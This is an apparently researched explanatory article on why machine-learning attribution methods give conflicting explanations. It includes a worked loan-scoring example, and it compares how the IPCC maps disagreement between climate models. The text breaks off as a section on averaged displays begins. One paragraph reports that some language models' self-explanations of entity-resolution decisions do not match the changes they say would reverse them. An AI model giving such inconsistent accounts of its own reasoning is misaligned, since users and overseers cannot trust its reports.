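# How to show people that attribution methods disagree about a model's decision

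## What attribution methods are and why they disagree

An attribution method assigns each input feature of a machine-learning model a number for its contribution to one of the model's outputs. A feature is one piece of the input, such as a column in a loan application, a word in a news article or a pixel in an X-ray. A positive number means the feature raised the output, and a negative number means it lowered it. People use these methods because most modern models are too large to understand by reading them. A neural network turns a loan application into a risk score through thousands or millions of multiplications, none of which is recognizable as a reason for the score.

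The oldest idea in the field is a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Researchers later applied it with features in place of players. Most of the other common methods appeared in the 2010s. Their inventors started from different intuitions about what a contribution is, and the methods often give different results for the same output of the same model. The results may differ in the top feature, the order of the features, or even the sign of a feature's contribution. This method disagreement becomes visible when someone runs an ensemble, which is the whole set of methods applied to one question, before any summary.

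Several kinds of people have to act on attributions. A loan officer must approve an application, refuse it or ask for more documents, and must be able to give a reason. A refused applicant needs to know what to contest and what to change before trying again. A clinician with a model's reading of a chest X-ray has to judge whether the model picked up the disease or something irrelevant on the film. However, *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, reports that Saporta and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on chest X-rays in 2022, and all seven did significantly worse than radiologists. Engineers use attributions to find out why a model fails on certain cases. A safety reviewer uses them to decide whether a model relies on something it should not, and so whether to approve its release.

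### Four methods and LIME

Let f(x) be the model's output on an input x with features x₁ to xₙ. Most methods also need a baseline b, the reference input against which they measure each feature's contribution. The baseline might be the average customer for a loan decision or an all-black image for a photograph.

Gradient times input is the cheapest of the four:

cᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The derivative is the slope of the output with respect to feature i at the input, and the method multiplies it by the feature's value. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the results are guaranteed to add up to the total change in output only when the model is linear.

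Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, uses slopes from many places instead of one:

cᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point b + α(x − b) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. For each feature, the method averages the slope along that line and multiplies it by the feature's change from baseline to input. Software approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 points. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness.

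Shapley values come from switching features on one at a time. Write v(S) for the model's output when the features in a set S keep their real values and all the others sit at the baseline. Then

cᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. So the Shapley value is the average change that a feature makes on arrival, over all possible orders of arrival. These values also satisfy completeness. They are expensive, since the number of sets doubles with each feature, and beyond about 20 features software generally has to estimate them. SHAP is the best-known family of such software. Its KernelSHAP version works with any model, while TreeSHAP exploits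 the structure of decision trees.

Removing one feature at a time needs the least explanation:

cᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to bᵢ)

The literature usually calls this occlusion, from its early use on images, where researchers covered a patch and watched the output change.

LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, so LIME describes a linear approximation of the model near that input. The answer depends on how wide a neighbourhood the weighting covers and which copies the software happened to draw.

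### One loan applicant, four answers

Take a lender whose model computes a risk score from the number of open accounts a, missed payments m and repayment history h:

f = 6a²m − 7ah

A higher score means a riskier applicant. Missed payments raise the score and a good repayment history lowers it, and both effects grow with the number of accounts. In the model's scaled units, the applicant has a = m = h = 1. The baseline is an empty credit file, with all three at 0. The applicant's score is 6 − 7 = −1, and the baseline's score is 0.

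| Method | Open accounts (a) | Missed payments (m) | Repayment history (h) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 5 | 6 | −7 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 2 | −3.5 | −1 |
| Shapley values | −0.5 | 3 | −3.5 | −1 |
| Removing one feature | −1 | 6 | −7 | −2 |

The slopes of f are 12am − 7h for a, 6a² for m and −7a for h. At the applicant's position, they are 5, 6 and −7. Because every feature equals 1 there, these slopes are also the gradient-times-input attributions. On the line from the baseline, all three features equal α, so the slopes become 12α² − 7α, 6α² and −7α. Their averages over α from 0 to 1 are 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 for a, 2 for m and −3.5 for h.

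A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it is added to the file, taken over all six orders in which the three features can be added to an empty file. The score is 0 for the empty file, for any single feature, and for m and h together. It is 6 with accounts and missed payments (a and m), −7 with accounts and repayment history (a and h), and −1 with all three. Adding a first, which happens in two of the orders, changes nothing. Adding it second changes the score by 6 if m is already there and by −7 if h is. Adding it last, which happens in the other two orders, changes the score by −1. The average for a is therefore (0 + 0 + 6 − 7 − 1 − 1)/6 = −0.5. The same calculation gives 3 for m and −3.5 for h.

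Removal subtracts the score without each input from the full score of −1. Without accounts, the score is 0, so a gets −1 − 0 = −1. Without missed payments, it is −7, so m gets −1 − (−7) = 6. Without repayment history, it is 6, so h gets −1 − 6 = −7.

Every figure in the table is correct, but the methods still split two against two on whether the open accounts raised or lowered this person's risk. An applicant wondering whether to close an account could get either answer, depending on which software the lender bought.

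The methods disagree because no feature in this model has an effect on its own. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) proved that a model's output breaks down into effects of single features and joint effects of several features, and showed that fourteen well-known methods differ in how they divide these effects among the features. The credit score consists entirely of joint effects: +6 from accounts with missed payments, and −7 from accounts with repayment history. Removal gives each feature the whole of every joint effect it takes part in, so *a* receives 6 − 7 = −1. Shapley values split each joint effect equally, so *a* receives 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. Integrated Gradients splits each joint effect in proportion to the features' exponents. Since *a* is squared in the first term, it receives two thirds of the 6 and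 half of the −7, or 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. Gradient times input multiplies each joint effect by the exponent of *a*, so *a* receives 12 − 7 = 5.

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a fair allocation, which rule out some of these divisions. One principle is that the shares of a joint effect must add up to that effect. Removal breaks it by allocating the same effect several times. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy all three principles, but one assigns +0.5 to a and the other −0.5, so the principles don't settle the sign of a's attribution.

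*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) identified the underlying problem that a single number per feature can't fully represent what features do in combination. It concluded that removal and Integrated Gradients serve two different goals. Sarpong and Commey speak of "disagreement without error", and hold that an attribution has meaning only together with the assumptions behind it. A loan officer and an applicant may need different assumptions, depending on what each wants to know.

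### Variation from settings, sampling and the choice of model

Attributions for one applicant can also differ for reasons other than the choice of method, and a display that doesn't separate the differences by cause will mislead people about how to reduce them.

Settings are one such reason, and the baseline is the setting that matters most. Suppose the lender measures against a person with one open account and nothing else (a = 1, m = h = 0). The baseline score is still 0, and the model and the applicant are unchanged, but Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and removal now all return (0, 6, −7). They no longer disagree about accounts because the applicant and the baseline no longer differ in accounts, which leaves nothing to credit or blame. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect on a smaller model, the product x₁x₂ with both features at 1. Integrated Gradients gives each feature one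 half from a baseline of (0, 0), but gives all the credit to the second feature from a baseline of (1, 0).

Less visible settings, such as how a feature is represented, can matter too. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines how SHAP and LIME explanations change when one numeric feature in a set of US census records is converted into bins. According to the paper, someone reading the explanation cannot tell whether a difference is meaningful or a by-product of data preparation.

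The line between a setting and a method is blurry. *GRANITE* (2026), which searches for regions of the data where explanations agree, defines disagreement as any difference that comes from how a method fills in absent features or how it counts interactions. By that definition, two runs of SHAP can disagree just as two methods can, if one fills in absent features with values drawn from the whole population and the other uses values that fit the rest of the applicant's file. The two versions coincide only when the features are independent, and features in a credit file rarely are.

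Sampling noise is easier to recognise. KernelSHAP and LIME both draw random samples, so a second run can give different numbers. In the credit example, the effect of adding accounts (a) ranges from −7 to +6 depending on the order, with an average of −0.5. If software estimated that average from 100 random orders, the standard error would be about 0.38, and roughly one run in eleven would report a positive number. With 10,000 orders, the standard error falls to 0.04 and the sign stops changing between runs. More sampling reduces this noise but doesn't close the gap between +0.5 and −0.5, because both figures are exact.

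Explanations also depend on which model the lender uses. A lender that trains several models on the same records may find that some are about equally accurate and make the same decision on most applicants, but reach it differently. For example, another model might use g = m − 2h, which gives this applicant the same score of −1. All four methods agree on any linear model with a zero baseline, and for this one they return (0, 1, −2), which differs from every row of the table.

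*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) measured how often models that make the same prediction have different SHAP attributions. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, kept only the cases where all five gave the same prediction, and compared their attributions in 93,510 pairings. In 35.4% of the pairings, the rank correlation between the two lists of features was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. On COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend, the leading reason was prior convictions under a tree-based model but age under logistic regression, for defendants whom both models rated high-risk.

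The paper explains this by the type of model. A linear model cannot represent a product of two features, so it has to spread that effect over individual features. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is less clear-cut than the paper suggests. The main study computed SHAP values with TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so some of the gap may come from the software. In a controlled follow-up on identical data splits, attributions from the tree-based model XGBoost had a correlation of 1.000 across random seeds. However, XGBoost makes almost no random choices on default settings, so a new seed may have rebuilt the same model. Attributions from neural networks that differed only in training run were not very stable, with a mean correlation of 0.552.

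The effect also does not appear everywhere. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared 27 similarly good models of wine quality from two model families, and LIME gave practically all of them the same top feature on every test case. According to the paper, LIME's linear approximation tends to produce one dominant feature whatever the model, whereas SHAP preserved more of the variation between models.

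Method disagreement is the difference that remains between methods' attribution scores when the model, input and baseline are the same and each method has run long enough for its scores to stabilize.

### How often the methods disagree

Michael Neely and colleagues reported low rank correlations between attribution methods in 2021. In 2022, Krishna, Han and colleagues named the problem and introduced measures of it in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They asked practitioners what they meant by disagreement, then looked for it among the methods.

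They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, all regular users of LIME, SHAP or gradient-based methods, for half an hour each. Twenty-two said that they almost always run several methods on the same prediction. Twenty-one, or 84%, had often met some form of disagreement. The sample is small and comes from two industries, so the percentage should not stand for the whole profession, but the interviews are more useful for what people counted as disagreement. Different top features counted for 21 of them, a flipped sign for 19, a different order among the top features for 18, and a different order between two particular features of interest, such as salary and credit score, for 16. Hardly anyone cared about the raw values. All but one thought that numbers from different methods were not comparable in the first place. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count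 towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. (A separate online study by the same authors looked at how practitioners choose between explanations that conflict.)

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, each of which compares two explanations of the same prediction. Four of them look only at the top k features, by size of attribution:

- Feature agreement is the share of the k places that go to features on both lists.
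- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position on both lists.
- Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign on both.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, work on any set of features the user picks. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. For n features without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all feature pairs that have the same relative order in both explanations.

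Rank correlation and sign agreement give different results for the loan applicant. All four methods order the features by size as h, m, a, so every d is zero and the rank correlation is 1 for all six pairs of methods. Sign agreement with k = 3 is also 1 between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, and between Shapley values and removal. For the other four pairs it is 2/3, below the 0.75 threshold that Krishna and colleagues use for non-trivial disagreement. With k = 2 it is 1 for every pair, because accounts is no longer included. A tool that tracked only the order of features, or checked the signs of only the top two, would therefore report full agreement on this applicant.

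Sign agreement also has a simpler meaning, common where people compare many models at once. It is the share of the ensemble that agrees on whether an effect is positive or negative. By this definition, agreement is four out of four for both missed payments and repayment history, and two out of four for accounts, which is the lowest possible share.

Krishna and colleagues ran LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, or used far more than the recommended number, so sampling noise accounts for little of the disagreement they found.

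The tabular datasets were COMPAS, with seven features, and German Credit, a standard set of loan records with 20. In the revised version of the paper, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants for a neural network on COMPAS, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, as the two do on the sign of a in the credit example, and the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad. Disagreement was at least as strong on German Credit as on COMPAS, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. In a further test with datasets of up to 128 features, overall disagreement did not change drastically with the number of features.

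The methods agreed less on text. For a news story classifier, rank agreement and signed rank agreement over the top 11 words were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was only 0.113.

On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they worked on whole regions of a photograph, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked on single pixels, had almost no rank correlation (0.001). This contrast suggests that the choice of unit can matter a great deal, but it does not isolate the effect of region size because the methods also differ between the two comparisons.

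The neural networks behind these figures were mediocre, with 73% accuracy on COMPAS and 64% on German Credit, and a lender would hardly deploy the second one. The measures are also strict. Rank agreement doesn't count a feature that comes third on one list and fourth on the other, and agreement on COMPAS rose under a softer version that gives partial credit for near misses. The rate of disagreement therefore depends on the data, the pair of methods and the measure, although it was moderate to high in most of the combinations tested.

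Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern in other settings. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations whose case studies include German credit data, found that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME do not always agree on the sign or size of a feature's attribution. This is notable because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP are both meant to compute Shapley values. The paper lists feature interactions, curved decision boundaries and sparse data among the likely causes.

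In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) applied LIME, Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT and attention weights to two language models that summarise news, BART and PEGASUS. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, and attention weights are numbers the model uses to combine words. Aswani and Shetty tested 500 articles from each of two datasets and added up word scores into sentence scores, but the four methods still differed significantly. They disagreed less when each article was cut into segments on related topics and a summary of each segment was explained separately. BART and PEGASUS date from 2019 and 2020 and are far smaller than the chatbots of 2026.

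Users can also ask a chatbot to explain its own decision. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested such explanations on the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Each model rated the importance of the features and described what change to the records would have reversed its decision. For ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama-3.1, the features in those changes overlapped little with the ones the model had rated important. Claude-4.6 was more consistent. The models generate these ratings as text and do not calculate them from their inputs, so the result does not measure disagreement between attribution methods. Users who see two incompatible lists of reasons may not distinguish between the two kinds of disagreement.

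## How climate science shows disagreement between models

Climate scientists had to decide how to show conflicting results long before most attribution methods existed. A climate model is a program that uses the laws of physics to simulate the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land. Processes too small to calculate directly, such as cloud formation, are represented by simplified formulas. Research centres simplify in different ways, so their models predict different changes, especially in rainfall, from the same greenhouse gas emissions.

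A multi-model ensemble is a set of such models that have all run the same experiment. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) coordinates the experiments. Its third, fifth and sixth phases supplied projections for the 2007, 2013 and 2021 reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. The models still disagree, even though they have improved. *Robustness and uncertainties in the new CMIP5 climate model projections* (2013) reports that the spread between models at the local level had not changed much, despite a massive increase in computing power.

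Part of that spread comes from chaotic weather rather than differences between models. Two runs of one model that start from almost identical conditions can produce different rainfall decades later. Climate scientists call this internal variability, and it resembles the sampling noise that makes two runs of KernelSHAP differ. Scientists changed the map rules several times as they tried to separate internal variability from real disagreement.

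### The multi-model mean

To map the change in rainfall by the end of the century, researchers typically take each model's average rainfall at each grid point for 2081–2100 and subtract its average for an earlier period, such as 1986–2005. They then average these changes over all the models and show the result at each point as a colour.

This average became the usual summary partly because it reduces noise. If 39 runs fluctuate independently, the random part of their average is about six times (√39) smaller than that of a single run. Errors specific to one model also partly cancel. Peter Gleckler and colleagues found in 2008 that the average of many models generally matched the observed climate better than individual models did. There was also no accepted alternative. The IPCC concluded in 2013 that no single agreed and robust method existed for quantifying the uncertainty of all climate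 projections. Most analyses in its report gave every model equal weight, an approach climate scientists call "one model, one vote".

The 2013 report also describes the limits of averaging the models. The average doesn't show whether the models agree, can smooth out differences between places, and doesn't match the state of any model in the ensemble. This mismatch matters to someone who studies crops or wildfires, for example, and needs temperature and rainfall values that are consistent with each other. The report suggests running such a study separately with each climate model's output.

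There are two ways to interpret the spread between models. If each model is treated as the truth plus a random error, adding models makes the average more precise. If the real climate is treated as one more member of the ensemble, adding models gives a better estimate of the spread but doesn't shrink it. Suppose 39 models predict rainfall changes with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The uncertainty is then about 1.6 points on the first interpretation and 10 on the second. IPCC reports have generally used the second. Even the second can understate the uncertainty, because CMIP takes the models that research centres choose to submit, and some of them share code and errors.

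### Map rules up to 2013

The IPCC's 2001 report already had a category for disagreement between models. According to GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports, the report's map of regional warming used nine models and required at least seven to agree. The map labelled regions where fewer than seven agreed as "inconsistent magnitude of warming".

The 2007 report coloured its rainfall maps by the multi-model mean and added small dots (stippling) where at least 90% of models agreed on the sign of the change. It left areas white where fewer than 66% agreed. Large parts of the maps were white, and many readers concluded that the models contradicted each other there.

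*Mapping model agreement on future climate projections* (Tebaldi, Arblaster and Knutti, 2011) showed that this conclusion was mostly wrong. Where greenhouse gases have little effect on rainfall, each model still produces a small increase or decrease by chance. If the sign in each of 21 models is a coin toss, 14 or more will agree only about 19% of the time, and the other 81% of such places will be white on the map. Readers can't tell from a count of signs whether the models all agree that little will happen.

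Tebaldi and colleagues also applied the 2007 rule to eight runs of a single model, which differed only in their starting conditions. Large white areas appeared again, although the model's underlying response to greenhouse gases was the same in every run. This is a strong test because it removes differences between models, and a designer of attribution displays could copy it by running one sampling-based method several times.

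Their alternative first tests whether each model's change is statistically significant. If half or fewer of the models show a significant change, the map shows the average in plain colour. If more than half do, the method compares the signs of the changes among those models only. If at least 80% of them agree, the place gets colour and stippling; otherwise it stays white. On the map for around 2020, most of the white disappeared, and for the eight runs of one model it disappeared entirely.

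Tebaldi and colleagues argue that the two cases call for different decisions. A water manager in a place with no detectable change can plan with the historical record of wet and dry years and the more reliable temperature projections. Where models predict large changes in opposite directions, the manager should expect the future to differ from the past but won't know how.

The 2013 report compared the change with internal variability, but not as Tebaldi and colleagues had proposed. In the IPCC's *Figure SPM.8*, stippling marked places where the average change was more than two standard deviations of internal variability and at least 90% of the models agreed on its sign. Hatching, or diagonal lines, marked places where the average change was below one standard deviation. All other areas were left unmarked and undefined.

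Hatching could therefore still mean either that every model predicted a small change or that large increases and decreases cancelled out in the average. The report acknowledged this and gave the Amazon as an example. It also showed the same rainfall projections side by side under five different rules. The colours stayed the same, but the dots, lines and white patches moved. The report concluded that different criteria could be justified for different purposes, and that there was no objective way to set the thresholds.

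McSweeney and Jones (2013), in *No consensus on consensus*, expected the IPCC's message about how far models agree to change between the 2007 and 2013 reports, mainly because the method of assessing agreement had changed. They saw no discernible difference between the CMIP3 and CMIP5 ensembles that would explain it. They also found that a map is harder to read when it combines the size, consistency and significance of a change, and that no single design suits every audience. An insignificant change in average rainfall can also mislead, because rainfall may become more variable and cause serious damage while its average stays the same.

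### The 2021 rules

IPCC reports after 2013 used hatching and stippling inconsistently. According to the *Atlas* chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report, a 2018 special report used cross-hatching where models agreed and stippling where trends were significant, while a 2019 special report used hatching where models disagreed and stippling where trends were insignificant.

The 2021 report set two principles for all its maps. Marks should not cover the results readers most need to see, because dots and lines make colours harder to see. Every place should fall into exactly one category. The report therefore left areas of agreement in plain colour and put lines over the doubtful ones. National delegations had asked for legends inside the figures and for captions that said "diagonal lines", since non-experts may not know what "hatching" means.

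The simple rule leaves a place unmarked if at least 80% of models agree on the sign of the change, and covers it with diagonal lines otherwise. The 80% threshold was a compromise. The report rejected 90% as too strict for rainfall and regional assessments, and avoided 66% because it could communicate weak confidence. One chapter used fewer than five models and required more than (n − 1)/n of them to agree, where n is the number of models, so all four had to agree in an ensemble of four. For the loan applicant, the simple rule would leave missed payments and repayment history unmarked and put diagonal lines over open accounts, where the four attribution methods split two against two.

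The advanced rule adds a test of size. A model shows a signal if its change exceeds

γ = √2 · 1.645 · σ

where σ is the standard deviation of 20-year averages in a long simulation without human influence. The factor √2 is there because the change is a difference between two such averages, and 1.645 corresponds to a 90% confidence level. Each place then falls into one of three categories:

- Robust signal: at least 66% of models exceed γ, and at least 80% of all models agree on the sign. The map shows plain colour.
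- No change or no robust signal: fewer than 66% of models exceed γ. The map has diagonal lines.
- Conflicting signals: at least 66% of models exceed γ, but fewer than 80% agree on the sign. The map has crossed lines.

*Calculation and hatching of the uncertainty in projected delta changes* (Iturbide, 2021) includes code for a South American example with 33 models. With 33 models, the thresholds are 22 models for the signal and 27 for the sign.

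To see how much the rules differ, suppose 30 models predict changes in rainfall at five places where σ is 3%, which makes γ about 7%. The 2013 rule hatches places where the models' average change is below 4.2%. It stipples places where the average change is above 8.5% and at least 90% of models agree on the sign.

| Predicted changes | Average | 2013 rule | 2021 simple rule | 2021 advanced rule |
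|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 models +14%, 3 models −2% | +12.4% | Stippling | No marks | No marks (robust signal) |
| All 30 models +3% | +3% | Hatching | No marks | Diagonal lines (no change or no robust signal) |
| 15 models +1%, 15 models −1% | 0% | Hatching | Diagonal lines | Diagonal lines (no change or no robust signal) |
| 15 models +20%, 15 models −20% | 0% | Hatching | Diagonal lines | Crossed lines (conflicting signals) |
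| 9 models +20%, 9 models −20%, 6 models +1%, 6 models −1% | 0% | Hatching | Diagonal lines | Diagonal lines (no change or no robust signal) |

Only the advanced rule separates the third place, where every model predicts almost no change, from the fourth, where half predict much more rain and half much less. But it doesn't flag the disagreement in the fifth place, because only 18 of the 30 models (60%) predict a large change there and the threshold is 66%. The rule of Tebaldi and colleagues would leave that place white, because its threshold is 50%.

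The two 2021 rules can also make maps of the same variable look different within one report. For maps of average rainfall change, Chapter 4 uses the advanced rule and Chapter 8 the simple one. The *Atlas* defends this by saying that the maps serve different purposes. A reader comparing the chapters could still see the same place unmarked in one and covered with diagonal lines in the other, as in the second row of the table.

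All of these rules work one grid box at a time, which tends to understate what models agree on over larger areas. Averaging over a region partly cancels random variation, so a signal appears sooner. The *Atlas* illustrates this with measurements. Only about 10% of weather stations show a significant trend in the heaviest day of rain each year, yet the IPCC judged it likely that such rain has intensified over the world's land as a whole. McSweeney and Jones also found that smoothing the projections over neighbouring areas gave more information about the signal in larger regions.

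### Large changes of uncertain direction

*Communicating potentially large but non-robust changes in multi-model projections of future climate* (Zappa, Bevacqua and Shepherd, 2021) measured how much of the 2013 map hid large changes whose sign the models disagreed on. Using the same 39 CMIP5 models under a high-emissions scenario, it found such changes in 58% of the map's unmarked area and 19% of its hatched area.

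Their method calculates the size of each model's change before averaging, so that increases and decreases cannot cancel:

γ_forced = √[ mean(β²/σ_y²) − 2f ]

β is a model's change, and σ_y is its year-to-year standard deviation. The term 2f removes the part that internal variability alone would produce, and f is about 0.05 when successive years are independent. Ordinary dots mark places where at least 90% of models agree on the sign, and open circles mark places where fewer agree but γ_forced is at least 1. At the fifth place in the table, σ_y would be about 13.4% if years were independent, which gives γ_forced ≈ 1.11 and an open circle.

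Zappa and colleagues use year-to-year variation as the standard of comparison because societies have already adapted to it. In the newer CMIP6 ensemble, open circles cover 22% of the world's land, including much of Central America, the Amazon and parts of the Sahel. In Quito, the average change for November to April is about zero, but individual models predict much wetter or much drier conditions.

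This seems to contradict Tebaldi and colleagues, who reported that models show significant changes of opposite sign in only a few places. Much of the difference comes from the definitions. Zappa and colleagues count a place as uncertain if 85% of models agree on its sign, whereas Tebaldi and colleagues would count it as agreement. A few models with very large changes can also push γ_forced above 1 even when most of the ensemble shows little change. The studies also used different generations of models, so neither figure is a general rate of disagreement.

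Climate models still often disagree about whether some variables will increase or decrease. In *Uncertainty in wind and solar projections depends on global and regional climate* (2026), most average regional changes in wind and solar energy measures were split almost evenly between increases and decreases, and only a few locations had consistent trends across models.

A map can also show how many results fall on each side and leave the judgement to the reader. The IPCC's *Figure 4.11* shows how many of five separate ensembles have significant drying or wetting in each region at 2 °C of global warming.

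### The confidence scale

Besides the map marks, which describe what the models do, the IPCC has a separate scale, adopted in 2010, for how confident its authors are in a finding. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a three-by-three grid, and confidence rises towards the corner with robust evidence and high agreement. Authors express confidence in five levels, from very low to very high. If they can also put a probability on the finding, they may use a likelihood term, such as "likely" for at least 66% or "very likely" for at least 90%.

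Agreement on this scale refers to the scientific literature, including theory and observations, not to the share of climate models that agree. The 2007 map used thresholds of 66% and 90% of models, and readers could easily take 90% of models to mean a 90% probability. Tebaldi and colleagues chose 50% and 80% partly to avoid this confusion. According to the 2013 report, readers cannot infer confidence from model agreement alone, because they also need to know whether the models match observations, depend on each other and represent the relevant processes.

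For example, Zappa and colleagues found that CMIP6 models agreed more than their predecessors that East Africa would get wetter. But observations had so far shown a drying trend, so the researchers advised caution. A map of agreement would show this change as an improvement, while the confidence scale gives authors a reason to express less confidence.

The scale depends on expert judgement, and authors don't always apply it in the same way. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors used the scale inconsistently in the previous full assessment and that the distinctions between its parts remained unclear. The 2021 report still kept the 2010 procedure, as the IPCC's *Box 1.1, Figure 1* shows.

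### Weighting and the hot models

Equal votes are hard to defend if some models are much better than others, or if one is nearly a copy of another. A scheme that Reto Knutti and colleagues published in 2017 addresses both problems. It gives model i a weight proportional to

wᵢ ∝ exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / [ 1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²) ]

where the sum runs over all other models j. Dᵢ is the model's distance from observations, so a poor match lowers the numerator. Sᵢⱼ is its distance from model j, so a close relative raises the denominator. If a centre submits the same model twice and no other model is similar, each copy has a denominator of 2, and together they count as one. The constants σ_D and σ_S determine how strict the two tests are, and researchers have to choose them.

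It is hard to decide which models should get more weight, because a model can reproduce past temperatures well and still be wrong about future rainfall. The 2013 report called it an open question whether past performance justified weights that would change the results much, with exceptions such as Arctic sea ice. The 2021 *Atlas* also counted models equally when measuring agreement, which it calls "model democracy", because scientists still found it hard to quantify how far models depend on each other.

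Weighting can change the result considerably. *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* (2020) used a statistical model that accounts for the links between climate models. In central North America, the plain average gave much higher temperatures than this method at most locations. In the other region, the plain average was lower, and the paper could not explain why. Such a reversal makes the weighted result harder to justify to someone who has to act on it.

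In *Simple uncertainty frameworks for selecting weighting schemes and interpreting multimodel ensemble climate*, Sansom, Stephenson and colleagues (2013) use statistical models to work out when "one model, one vote" is justified and when another weighting is better. McSweeney, Jones and Rowell select 8 to 10 models for regional studies instead of weighting them. They leave out the least realistic models for each region and aim to preserve the range of possible futures.

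The CMIP6 climate models made it urgent to decide whether every model should count equally. Climate sensitivity is the long-term warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The IPCC's 2021 report drew on past climates, observed warming and the physics of clouds to give a best estimate of 3 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. Several CMIP6 models had sensitivities above 5 °C, which raised the unweighted average. The IPCC therefore departed from its usual practice and used other evidence to constrain its projections of global temperature. Many other researchers continued to average all the models equally.

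Zeke Hausfather and colleagues called this the "hot model" problem in a 2022 commentary in *Nature*. They recommended either leaving out models whose warming is implausible or comparing all models at the same level of global warming instead of the same date. The online version of the *Atlas* lets users compare models at 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 °C of warming. The maps then keep the hot models' information about regional patterns without being distorted by how fast those models warm. They don't show when the warming will arrive, though, so planners who need dates still have to consider the models' speed of warming.

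The episode is the clearest case in which climate scientists stopped giving every model equal weight. They did so because they had independent evidence about the quantity in question, which they rarely have for rainfall at a single grid point.

### Storylines

A storyline is a physically coherent account of one way the climate could develop. Planners receive a few storylines instead of an average or a probability range. Shepherd (2017), in *Communicating uncertainty in circulation aspects of climate change*, gives the main argument for them, which is that there is no obvious basis for treating a multi-model ensemble as a probability distribution, and that low confidence in a projection does not mean the risk is small.

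To build storylines, researchers look for the physical causes of the disagreement. In 2017, Zappa and Shepherd did this for European winters. They traced the differences between models partly to how strongly the upper atmosphere warms over the tropics and how the high-altitude winds circling the Arctic change. Combining strong or weak tropical warming with stronger or weaker winds gives four storylines, each with its own pattern of wind and rain. A water authority can test its plans against all four, whereas their average might describe a future that none of the causes would produce.

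Zappa and colleagues recommend storylines for the regions they mark with open circles, where models predict large changes but disagree on the direction. However, someone must choose which causes to include, and may leave out an important one. Storylines also usually come without probabilities, so a planner who can prepare for only one future gets little help in choosing it. Finally, they depend on explaining why the models differ, which is not always possible.

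### The seventh assessment

The IPCC is preparing its seventh assessment. It records that governments agreed on the outlines of the three main reports in February 2025. Experts reviewed the first draft of the physical science report between August and October 2026. *Background material* (2026), an IPCC paper on assessment methods, includes sections on artificial intelligence and systematic reviews.

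Publication dates remain unsettled. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported on 4 December that governments had agreed a budget for 2027 but put off a decision on the timeline. All four options under discussion in October would complete the physical science report in April or May 2028 (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). The IPCC has not replaced its 2021 map rules or its 2010 confidence scale, so both remain current.

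## The case for one averaged result with its spread

A loan officer who must make one decision from four conflicting lists of attributions has to combine them by eye or pick the list that suits a decision already made. An averaged display combines the lists by the same fixed rule for every applicant. It shows one number per feature and, in better versions, how far the methods differ. Supporters expect the errors of individual methods to partly cancel, as the errors of individual climate models do when the models are averaged.

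### Cancelling the quirks of single methods

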